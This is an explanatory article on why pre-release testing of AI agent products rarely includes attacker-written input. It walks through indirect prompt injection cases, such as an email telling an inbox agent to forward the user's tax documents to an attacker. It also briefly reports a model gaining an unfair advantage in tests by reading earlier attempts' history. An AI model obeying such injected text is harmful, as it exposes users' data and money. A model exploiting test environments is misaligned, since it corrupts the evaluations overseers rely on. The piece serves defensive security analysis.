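# Why pre-launch evaluations of AI agent products miss inputs written by attackers

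## What agents read and how they are tested before release

An AI agent product is software in which a language model reads content and takes actions with tools on a user's behalf. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, an agent product sends the email, edits the file or clicks the button itself. To do that, it has to read material that neither its user nor its developer wrote, such as messages, web pages, shared documents and the output of other programs. Some of this material comes from strangers, a few of whom want the agent to act for them instead of for the user.

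Attacker-written input is content written to make an agent act against its user. The attack is usually called prompt injection. In August 2026, the practitioners who compile a list of language-model risks for OWASP, a non-profit security foundation, ranked it first for the third year in a row. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the number of recorded incidents is still fairly low.

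Companies test agent products before releasing them, but a test can reveal a weakness to attacks hidden in what the agent reads only if some of that text is hostile. A test made up of ordinary requests and ordinary content may include no hostile text. How often this happens, and how much hostile text a test would need to reveal the weakness, are empirical questions.

### One task, step by step

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers on attacks and defences, describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent starts with two prompts: a system prompt, in which the developer sets out the product's job and limits, and the user's request. It may then fetch background documents from a database, and may write out some reasoning. Next, the model produces a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool (open a page, search the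 inbox, send a message) and the details it needs. Ordinary software executes the call and returns the result to the model as more text. The loop repeats until the task is done.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of an attacker's text entering this loop. Atlas is a web browser whose agent views pages, clicks and types as its user would. The user asks the agent to review unread emails and summarise the key points. The agent opens the inbox, where an email from an attacker contains instructions to drop the user's request and forward sensitive tax documents to an address the attacker controls.

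That email reaches the model as part of a tool result, just as harmless newsletters do. If the model treats it as material to summarise, the user gets a summary with one odd item in it, but if the model treats it as an instruction, it searches for the tax documents and sends them. The attacker needs only an email address to write to, and doesn't need access to the product or a mistake by the user.

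Besides email, OpenAI lists attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages as ways for attackers to reach an agent. An attacker who succeeds could make the agent do roughly anything the user can do in a browser, including sending money and deleting files in the cloud.

### Why the model does not keep data and instructions apart

Conventional software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and has largely solved it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the data to the database separately so that it can never interpret the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that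 language models have no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as commands and the rest as data. David C thinks prompt injection may never go away the way SQL injection mostly has. OpenAI, which has a commercial reason to be more optimistic, also calls it unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

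Developers use markers in the text to tell the model whether a passage came from the developer, the user or a tool. However, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the source of a passage largely by how it sounds, and tend to rely on the sound over the label when the two conflict.

There is also a formal argument, from Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. Take the model's internal representation of a piece of text, and try to guess from it alone whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If the two are equally likely, the lowest error rate that any method of guessing can reach is

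½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two families of representations lie. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Error-free guessing therefore requires zero overlap. But words such as "you" and "write" occur in instructions and in data alike, and each enters the model as the same list of numbers wherever it came from, so at the entrance there is always some overlap.

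Context changes those numbers deeper in the model, and there Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of proving it. A sceptic could fairly question that assumption. If its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out a guarantee that comes from the model alone. It does not estimate how often attacks succeed, and it does not cover a product in which a program outside the model decides which tool calls may go ahead.

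### The user as attacker and the user as victim

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. At first the attacker was usually the user, who typed into a chatbot to get round its restrictions or extract its hidden instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the name *indirect prompt injection* for attacks in which a third party places instructions in content an application is likely to retrieve. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications of their own. An attacker could leave the text on a public page or send it by email.

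David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV for the system to approve it. The candidate has no access to the system, and the recruiter, who does have access, has typed nothing unusual.

A little notation makes the difference exact. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, write the model's input as three parts: the system prompt *s*, the user's message *u*, and the data segments *d*, which hold web pages, documents, tool outputs and the like. The model should follow *s* and *u* and treat *d* as inert. In a direct attack the hostile text is in *u*. In an indirect one it is inside *d*, while *u* stays perfectly ordinary. (Wang and colleagues also count a supply-chain route, in which the attacker tampers with training data or with the database that the agent consults.)

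A tester can imitate a hostile user just by typing hostile messages, but imitating an attacker who uses email takes more setup. The tester has to write the email, put it in a realistic inbox and give the agent an innocent reason to open it. A company could try thousands of hostile user messages on its product without ever testing an attack by email.

### Wording and wiring

Some attacks, called structural exploits, work because of what a product reads, what it may do, and where it can send data. Many different wordings would succeed. The agent in OpenAI's example reads mail from strangers, can open the user's tax documents, and can send messages to any address. An attacker who gets the model to treat an email as an instruction can have the agent send them those documents. David C warns against filters that block known phrases because an attacker can always rephrase.

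On this view, the worst outcome is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, so the remedy lies mainly in the design. David C recommends a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Strangers have no right to send mail from the user's account, so an agent reading strangers' mail should not be able to send it either. Under this rule, the agent cannot send out the tax documents, whatever the email contains.

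Other failures depend on a particular wording. The model ignores a plain request to forward the documents but obeys the same request in an unusual style. The developer can train the model to resist that style, but the route by which the documents can leave stays open to the next phrasing that works. Most real attacks need both an open route and wording that gets past the model, so the distinction is one of emphasis, but it still matters for testing. A handful of hostile emails, if the tests include them, should expose a failure that nearly any wording can trigger, but will almost certainly miss one that only one wording in a thousand can trigger.

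Some systems resist injected text by design, such as CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Testers have to examine the design itself because, as Damianakis and Psounis point out, rewriting the injection cannot test such a system.

### The usual tests

Before release, companies test agents using some mix of four practices. A usage-based test set contains tasks taken from, or modelled on, what ordinary users ask the product to do, and the score is usually the share of tasks that the agent completes properly. In internal use, or dogfooding, a company's staff use the product before the public does and report what goes wrong. Anthropic, for example, gave its staff early versions of its model Claude Opus 5 and collected their complaints.

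Red teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a system fail. OpenAI has tested its browser agent, Atlas, with both human testers and a language model that it trained to attack the agent. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find and report, can come late. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Claude Opus 5 when it published the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) in July 2026.

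Trials by staff who use the product for their own work, and test sets based on typical usage, include attacker-written inputs only if someone adds them or an attacker happens to send one. Red teams and bounty hunters attack the product deliberately, and their results are usually reported as an attack success rate.

### Counting successes

The basic unit of an attack test is the scenario, which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the task might be to summarise the inbox, and the goal might be to steal the tax documents. After each run, a checker, often a short program, determines whether the attacker's goal was met. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach the goal. It has two versions that are easy to confuse.

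Suppose testers attack each of five scenarios 20 times, and five of the 100 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, so it depends on where the five successes fell. If all five were in the inbox scenario, the rate is 20%, and the product is vulnerable only there. If there was one in each scenario, the rate is 100%, and an attacker who keeps trying can succeed in any of them.

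Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports two similar attack success rates with different distributions across scenarios. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each scenario, against the model with extended reasoning switched on and without its additional safeguards. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts in coding tasks and 0.54% in computer-use tasks, where the model operates a graphical interface. The coding successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, while the computer-use successes, about 15 out of 2,800 attempts, all occurred in one of 14 scenarios.

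That second pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. If every attempt had the same independent 0.54% probability of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.0054)²⁰⁰, or about 66%, and attacks would have succeeded at least once in about nine of the 14 scenarios. They succeeded in only one, in roughly one of every 13 attempts. Testers who left out that scenario would have reported a success rate of zero.

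The result also depends on whether the attacker can learn. A fixed attack set is a collection of attack texts, written in advance, that testers replay unchanged against every system. It is cheap, repeatable and fair for comparing products, but it measures robustness to what Damianakis and Psounis call "a frozen distribution", and real attackers can use attacks outside it. An adaptive attacker sees how the system responds and revises the attack. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a set of tests on seven agents, the original attack texts succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks and the adapted ones on 30.66% to 95.41%. Some of that gap must come from the number of tries, since the adaptive attacker had up to 64 at each task and the original text had one. A success rate therefore means little without its attempt budget, the number of tries the attacker was allowed.

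A high attack success rate in adaptive tests is better evidence of what a determined attacker could eventually find than of how many users will be harmed. Anthropic describes its own adaptive tests as deliberately permissive, because the attacker optimises directly against the test scenarios and may fail many times without penalty. Real attackers seldom know exactly how the target is set up, and every failed attempt risks detection.

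## Why a sample of ordinary use says little about attackers

Engineers tested software on samples of ordinary use long before language models existed. The theory behind this practice comes largely from John Musa, who managed software projects at Bell Labs in the 1970s. Its central idea is the operational profile, a list of the tasks a system performs and the probability of each. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, proposed dividing development and testing effort among a product's functions according to how much people use them.

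In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa gives an example from an AT&T call-forwarding product. Processing fax calls made up 17% of the profile, so the testers gave it 85 of their 500 test cases. Within each task, they chose the details, such as whether the fax went to a local number, with equal probability.

If test cases have the same mix as real requests, the share that fail in testing is an estimate of the share that will fail in use. Musa, who taught courses in this method, reports that after AT&T adopted it, customers found a tenth as many problems in one of its switching systems, and testing took half as long.

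### Average case and worst case

Let P(x) be the probability that ordinary use produces the input x, and f(x) the probability that the product fails on x. A test based on an operational profile estimates the average failure rate

F = Σ P(x) f(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. A very rare input adds almost nothing to F, even if the product fails on it every time. That is reasonable when inputs arrive by chance. An attacker, however, looks for an input with a high f(x) and doesn't care how small P(x) is. The attacker's success therefore depends on the worst case, the maximum of f(x), and F puts no useful limit on it.

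The formula implies only that f(x) cannot exceed F/P(x). Suppose F is one in a million, and ordinary use produces a particular email once in a billion tasks. The limit on f(x) for that email is then 1,000, which rules out no possible value of f(x) because a probability cannot exceed 1.

In an indirect attack, the user chooses the task, *t*, and the attacker writes only some of the text the agent reads, *a*. An attacker who sends one text to many users can therefore hope for a success rate of

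max over *a* of Σ P(t) f(t, a)

which is an average over tasks but a maximum over hostile texts. Usage data are useful for the average, because they show how often agents open mail from strangers, for example. They contain nothing about *a* unless attackers have already been at work.

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, asked whether security could be measured statistically, as reliability is. In reliability theory, a fault is a set of inputs on which the program fails, and a failure happens when ordinary use includes one of those inputs. Littlewood and colleagues thought much of this theory carried over to security, but concluded that security never has the fixed operational profile that reliability has, in which the probability of each input stays the same. Those probabilities keep changing because attackers abandon approaches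 that stop looking promising, learn about the system as they go, and invent attacks that nobody had imagined at the start. Deswarte and Kaâniche, in *Towards Quantitative Security Evaluation*, rate the usual model of independent random failures as fine for hardware faults, roughly fine for most software bugs and "Not OK for attacks".

Littlewood and colleagues suggested measuring security against the attacker's effort instead of time. Effort here includes money, hours and skill. Their security function is

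R(e) = P(E > e)

where E is the effort needed for the next breach, so R(e) is the probability that the system withstands an attacker who spends *e*. A test on ordinary tasks tells the company about R(e) only where *e* is close to zero, because hardly anyone was attacking. R(e) also need not fall to zero as effort grows. A product whose design blocks a dangerous action altogether could withstand unlimited effort at that action. Effort is hard to measure, though, and Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, devoted two experiments to the difficulties of measuring it and the attacker's reward.

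### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company tests an agent product on 2,000 ordinary tasks. Hostile text appears in one task in 10,000, and 2% of hostile texts succeed.

On average, 2,000 tasks contain 0.2 hostile texts. The probability that they contain none is (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%. The probability that any one task ends in a successful attack is 0.0001 × 0.02, or one in 500,000. The probability that the test includes at least one successful attack is therefore 1 − (1 − 0.000002)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.4%. Butler and Finelli use the same formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for the probability that a program fails at least once in *n* inputs.

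The company then releases the product, and users give it ten million tasks a day. At the same rates, about 1,000 of those tasks contain hostile text and about 20 attacks succeed every day, even before any attacker targets anyone in particular.

| Ordinary tasks | Hostile texts, on average | Chance of at least one hostile text | Chance of at least one successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 18% | 0.4% |
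| 30,000 | 3 | 95% | 6% |
| 1,500,000 | 150 | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A clean result on the 2,000 tasks barely distinguishes a fairly resistant product from one that obeys every hostile text it reads. The first product has a 99.6% chance of a clean result, and the second has an 82% chance. The second probability divided by the first, called the likelihood ratio, is about 0.82, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the result was no evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this ratio to work out how much evidence a clean safety test provides. Someone who initially thought the company was equally likely to have either product should, after a clean result, still give a 45% probability to the one that obeys everything.

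The example treats tasks as independent, but one hostile email might reach thousands of inboxes at once. Successful attacks would still average 20 a day, but they would come in bursts, and a small test would be even more likely to contain no hostile text.

The 2% success rate could also mean different things. If every hostile text works one time in 50, an attacker has to keep trying. If one text in 50 works every time, an attacker who finds it can send it to everyone, and far more than 2% of attacks can then succeed.

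### Why a larger sample is only a partial answer

The 2,000-task test is too small, and it also draws on the wrong inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a test can miss failures either because queries after release differ from those in the test or because there are far more of them. A behaviour that never appears in a small beta test can still appear among billions of requests.

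Their method addresses the problem of sample size. They estimate the probability that each query would produce bad behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did, and extrapolate how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. In tests of whether models would give out dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

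Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that the people misusing the model do not adapt. A company that applied their method to 2,000 tasks with no hostile text would get a forecast only for ordinary tasks, even if the extrapolation worked well.

Testing for very rare failures is impractical even with an ideal sample. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered control software that was allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

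Most agent products do not have to meet aviation standards, and a large company could probably run the 1.5 million tasks in the table. But Butler and Finelli's calculation assumes that the probability of failure per input stays constant, and attackers change that probability as they learn which inputs work. Butler and Finelli note that estimation gets harder when the probability varies over time.

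### The rule of three

Suppose that none of the 2,000 tasks goes wrong. The company can still put an upper limit on the failure rate, using a rule that is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for surgeons who had reported operations with no complications. If an event has not happened in *n* patients, and *n* is over 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. They call this Hanley's formula.

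If an event has probability *p*, the probability of not seeing it in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives *np* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. If *p* were larger than 3/*n*, the chance of not seeing the event in *n* trials would be less than 5%.

For 2,000 tasks, the upper bound is 0.15%, or about one in 667. This bound is correct in the worked example, where the true rate of successful attacks is one in 500,000. But it is very loose at the scale of the released product, where a failure rate of 0.15% would mean 15,000 failures a day.

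The bound applies to the population that the 2,000 tasks came from, which is ordinary use, including whatever hostile text it contains. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, defines *n* as the number of patients in the population studied and notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. By this logic, a trial of 2,000 adults gives no bound for children.

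For an agent product, the relevant subgroup is tasks that contain hostile text. The test in the worked example most likely includes none. With no such trials, the test puts no upper bound on the success rate of hostile texts, so its result is compatible with a product that obeys every attacker. If the sample happens to include one hostile text and the product resists it, the exact 95% upper bound on that rate is still 95%.

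Bounding the attack success rate at 2% would take about 150 hostile texts, all unsuccessful. Ordinary use would contain that many in about 1.5 million tasks. Testers could write 150 themselves, but the bound would then apply to texts like theirs, which may be easier to resist than those an attacker would choose. Kaur says that, in general, test inputs must match real inputs, and lists this as a separate requirement from having a large enough sample.

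### What usage-based tests measure well

Attack tests cannot replace tests based on ordinary use. An agent that refused to open any email would pass every test of email attacks, but it would be useless for summarising an inbox, and testers would only find that out by giving it ordinary tasks. They also need ordinary tasks to find accidental harm, such as an agent deleting the wrong file because it misunderstood its user. Moderate samples are enough to find failures that are reasonably common. Kaur calculates that if a harm occurs in 1% of trials, 299 trials are enough to keep the chance of missing it in every trial below 5%.

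The best recent evidence for usage-based testing comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had an unreleased model write the next reply in each. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the replies and compared these predicted rates with the rates after release. Across four releases, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

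They also compared their forecasts, in categories such as hate speech and sexual content, with results from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulated conversations predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in seven. The sample is small, but the result suggests that prompts chosen for difficulty are a poor guide to everyday misbehaviour.

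Realistic tasks also make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. A detector model classified at least 98.9% of runs from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

The study was not designed to measure attacks hidden in what an agent reads. Its main experiments excluded conversations with file attachments, traffic from business customers, and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they missed some important routes for attacker-written text. Even with a sample of about 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour reliably only if it occurred in at least one conversation in 35,000. The successful attacks in the worked example are about 14 times rarer. The researchers recommend other kinds of test for rare, severe failures,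 and note that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

An average failure rate also doesn't reflect severity, because it counts a clumsy summary the same as a stolen tax return. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats severity as a separate dimension from consistency.

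Musa's method for building operational profiles lets testers adjust the frequencies for critical operations, so a company could classify "read an email from an attacker" as critical and give it several hundred test cases. That would improve the evaluation, but the profile would determine only how many hostile emails to include. The testers would still have to decide what those emails contained.

### When ordinary use does contain attacks

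The argument is weaker for untargeted attacks that are common enough to appear in usage logs. If hostile text appeared in one task in 100 instead of one in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 tasks would contain about 20 hostile texts. The test would have a 33% chance of showing at least one successful attack if 2% of them succeeded, and a 98% chance if 20% did. A usage-based test set would work for these attacks much as it does for ordinary bugs.

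Littlewood and colleagues allowed for a similar case, in which many attackers each make a small effort, one after another. The system's owner might then reasonably treat breaches as random events with a steady rate. The rate would rise as attackers learned and fall as they ran out of easy ideas, but these effects might roughly cancel. They also doubted that the owner would see much difference between an inventive attacker's inputs and the unforeseen inputs that arise naturally. They left these questions to experiment, and warned that the owner may not notice every breach, in which case the logs would understate the rate.

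Logs from an earlier product also show only the attacks made on that product. Williams and colleagues say that their forecasts hold only for traffic like their sample, and should not be taken as evidence about a model that gains substantially new abilities. A company releasing its first browser agent has no logs of attacks on it. If the agent becomes popular, attackers have more reason to write inputs that target it.

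Ordinary tasks can reveal some cases where an agent mistakenly follows instructions in the material it reads. Many harmless emails contain instructions, such as a request to reply by Friday or to click a link to confirm an address. If an agent acts on these when its user asked only for a summary, testers who check for unrequested actions will see the mistake. An agent that passes this check may still follow instructions that an attacker wrote to trick it.

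## What companies disclose about test sets and internal use

Most companies keep their test sets private, but several have published guides to building them. Developers call the automated tests in these sets "evals", short for evaluations. The most detailed is Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which draws on the company's work and its customers' experience.

### Building a test set from ordinary use

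Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Before launch, a team can base tasks on the checks its developers already make by hand and on what users commonly try to do. After launch, it can add tasks from the bug tracker and support queue, prioritizing the failures that affect users most. Anthropic argues that a small set is enough at first because early changes to an agent often have large, obvious effects.

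Next, the team defines success for each task clearly enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Anthropic also suggests writing a reference solution, an answer known to pass, to prove that the task can be solved. If an agent fails a task in all 100 attempts, the task itself is probably flawed.

The team then runs the agent in a test environment that works like the real product and starts each attempt from a clean copy of it. In some of Anthropic's tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of earlier attempts.

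A grader scores each attempt. It can be a program, a language model or a person. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a customer-support agent handling a refund. A program checks that the ticket is resolved, that the refund went through and was within a limit, and that the agent verified the customer's identity. A language model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly.

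Anthropic generally prefers to grade what an agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents often find good solutions that testers didn't expect. This is sensible for ordinary tasks, but it could hide a successful attack. If the support agent paid the refund correctly and also sent the customer list to a stranger, it could still pass every check in the example. To catch this, testers would need to add both hostile text to the test set and a grader that checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

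Finally, the team sets a pass mark. A single task can count as passed when every grader passes it or when a weighted score reaches a threshold. Across a test set, Anthropic expects a score near 100% on tasks the agent already handles and a low initial score on tasks chosen because the agent struggles with them.

Results vary between runs, so a team may also want to know how often the agent succeeds several times in a row. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. A pass mark that suits ordinary tasks can therefore be too lenient for attacks. An agent that resists a particular attack 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of resisting it 100 times in a row.

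OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) describes a similar process for business leaders. People who know the work write a "golden set" of dozens of example inputs, each paired with the output they want. They also review 50 to 100 outputs from an early version of the system and count the errors by type. After launch, the company samples its logs, sends ambiguous or costly cases to experts, and adds their judgements to the test set.

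In the manual for its Evals tool, OpenAI tells developers to use test data that represents the inputs they expect. The manual's example is a model that sorts IT support tickets into three categories. A person labels each ticket with the right category, and a program checks whether the model's answer matches.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for making agents, lets developers build test sets of up to 100 cases. According to Microsoft's *Create or modify a test set to evaluate your agent*, developers can write the questions themselves, import them from a spreadsheet, reuse them from test chats, take them from real users' conversations, or have the software generate them from the agent's instructions and documents. One reason to generate questions, according to Microsoft's *Who evaluates the evaluators?*, is that compliance rules or company policy prevent many developers from accessing real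 conversations.

### Where attackers come in

None of the companies asks for attacker-written content in these guides to test sets. The omission is most noticeable in OpenAI's guide for business leaders, because its main example is a system that turns inbound sales emails into booked demonstrations and so has to read mail from strangers. OpenAI does tell companies to include edge cases that are "rare but costly if mishandled". A hostile email fits that description, but the team would have to think of including one itself.

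Anthropic recommends balanced test sets that include both cases where the agent should do something and cases where it shouldn't. Its example is web search, but a team could apply the same idea to following instructions. Anthropic also mentions using language models to play users in long adversarial conversations, but the attacker in those conversations is the user, not someone who wrote something the agent reads.

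The format of a Copilot Studio test set makes indirect attacks awkward to include. Each row of an imported spreadsheet has a question, an expected response and a testing method, but no column for the emails or documents the agent will read. To test such an attack, a developer would have to put a hostile document in one of the agent's connected sources. Generating test questions automatically is unlikely to help, because generation fails if any question violates the agent's content moderation settings.

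The companies treat testing for attacks as separate from ordinary quality testing, and document it separately. OpenAI's *Red teaming* recommends evals to measure whether a system behaves as intended, and red teaming for adversarial, abusive or unexpected inputs, which ordinary quality testing may miss. Microsoft advises organisations to require red teaming before they approve an agent for production, and warns that otherwise a real attacker will be the first to test it this way. In November 2025, Microsoft previewed new features in a tool that automates red teaming. According to Microsoft (2025), the tool has more than 20 attack strategies and can test for prompt injection.

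*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google catalogues known attacks, generates variants of them, and runs these against products such as Gmail and Docs, with and without each new defence.

| Document | Source of test inputs | Attacker-written content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, guide to evals | Manual checks, common tasks, reported failures | Not requested |
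| OpenAI, guide for business leaders | Experts' examples, real situations, logs | Not requested, though rare and costly cases are |
| OpenAI, Evals manual | Data like the expected inputs | Not requested |
| Microsoft, Copilot Studio test sets | Written, imported or generated questions, test chats, real users' questions | Not requested |
| OpenAI, red teaming page | Adversarial test cases | Hostile inputs in general |
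| Microsoft, red teaming guidance | Adversarial inputs | Hostile inputs in general |
| Gavish, on Google's own tests | Known attacks and generated variants | Used in tests of Gmail, Docs and other products |

This division of labour can work well in a company that has both a product team and a red team, but a small company that reads only the guide to evals could follow every step and never test a hostile input. The tools for the two jobs are converging. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform to shut down on 30 November 2026 and recommends that developers move to Promptfoo, an open-source program that does both evaluation and red teaming (OpenAI, 2026).

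### What development teams report

Guides describe recommended practice, which may differ from what teams do. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Fourteen had agents in production and six had pilots. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents, and based their main results on the 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use.

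Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. These teams lacked even the ordinary test set that the guides describe, and relied on user feedback, monitoring after release, and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. The other five built their own benchmarks, four of them from existing material such as logs, support tickets and test cases.

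In the survey, 74% of respondents said people check their agent's outputs, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. Only 31 people answered this question, so even if the sample was representative, the 95% confidence interval for the 74% figure runs from about 57% to 86%.

The interviewed teams said they put quality and correctness ahead of security, which they handled mainly by limiting what the agent can do. One team's agent, for example, investigates faults in live software and writes bug reports for engineers, but cannot change the live system. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

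Limits like these can block a structural exploit whatever the attacker writes, so a team that relies on them is not necessarily neglecting security. But 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data, and a reviewer who checks an answer for accuracy may not notice data leaving by another route. Testing with hostile inputs is one way to check whether the limits work, but the study's main results don't show how many teams do this.

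Pan and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own professional networks, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. They present their results as qualitative evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### Staff and invited users

Some companies release an agent to their own staff first. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they do this to reduce reliability and security risks, since mistakes matter less inside the company and people can supervise the agent more closely. Employees were the main users of 52% of the surveyed agents, even after deployment.

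A company can learn a lot about quality from internal use. Anthropic first developed Claude Code, its coding agent, by making quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. It added evals later, first for narrow matters such as concision and file edits, then for more complex ones such as over-engineering. Anthropic says manual testing, internal use and intuition can take a team surprisingly far early on. It values user feedback for revealing problems developers did not anticipate, but notes that such feedback is sparse and users rarely explain why something failed.

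Staff will probably seldom encounter hostile inputs, but this is an inference, because neither these companies nor Pan and colleagues report how much attacker-written text reaches staff accounts. Much of the content in a work account comes from colleagues and known business partners, and the company's mail filters may remove some of the rest. Attackers are unlikely to write text aimed at a product they don't know exists. Staff who want the product to succeed will mostly give it useful work.

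Staff may also fail to notice a successful attack. An employee who asks for an inbox summary and gets a good one sees no reason to report a problem, even if the agent also forwarded a file to a stranger.

The chance that an internal trial includes a successful attack also depends on the trial's size. If 500 employees each gave an agent 20 tasks a day for 30 days, the agent would receive 300,000 tasks. At the rates in the earlier worked example, the trial would include about 30 hostile texts and have a 45% chance of at least one successful attack. If staff accounts contained a tenth as much hostile text, the chance would fall to 6%. A large internal trial could therefore reveal a weakness, but only if someone noticed the attack.

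Internal trials may still expose an agent to some hostile inputs. Employees receive phishing emails, staff at a well-known AI company may be unusually attractive targets, and some engineers enjoy trying to break their colleagues' products. Counting the hostile texts in staff accounts during a trial would help show how much exposure it provides.

Automated tests that run on a real account can also miss inputs written by attackers. In Copilot Studio, the developer chooses a user profile for each evaluation, and the agent uses the knowledge sources and tools that the developer has in production. Microsoft presents this as a way to make results reflect real behaviour. This makes the test more realistic, but the agent will not encounter hostile text unless someone has sent it to those sources.

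A limited preview adds outside users, whose inboxes and files are probably more varied than those of staff. These users are still likely to be cooperative unless the company invites people to attack the product. Google does this at live hacking events, where it gives invited security researchers access to features before release. Gavish says that working with outside researchers has helped Google confirm and fix problems quickly, but does not say how many flaws the events have uncovered.

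### What developers publish

The broadest survey of public safety information about agents is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026). From 95 candidates, they selected 30 prominent agents that the public could use by the end of 2025: 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 platforms for business tasks. For each agent they filled in 45 fields, such as its developer, tools and safety tests, using public information and correspondence with developers. They did not test the agents.

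The AI Agent Index found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents it covers, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the index's website, these were the only four of the 13 most autonomous agents whose developers disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

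These figures cover safety tests of every kind, so at most five of the 30 developers' entries could include published internal results on hostile content. More developers described defences than published results. Staufer and colleagues found documented defences against prompt injection for seven agents. Perplexity, for instance, had published research on resisting prompt injection, but the researchers found no safety test results for its browser agent, Comet.

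Even when a developer mentions a test, outsiders may learn little from it. HubSpot, which sells software for sales and marketing teams, reported that an outside firm had done penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a system) on its Breeze agents. HubSpot did not publish the method or the results.

The other developers may have run tests without disclosing them. Staufer and colleagues recorded "None found" when they could not find public information, and "None" only when they had confirmed an absence. They acknowledge that they may have missed internal evaluations because they relied on public information. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and only four sent substantive comments. A company may also test extensively without publishing the results. Google, for example, describes an extensive programme of simulated attacks on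 Workspace but publishes no success rates from it.

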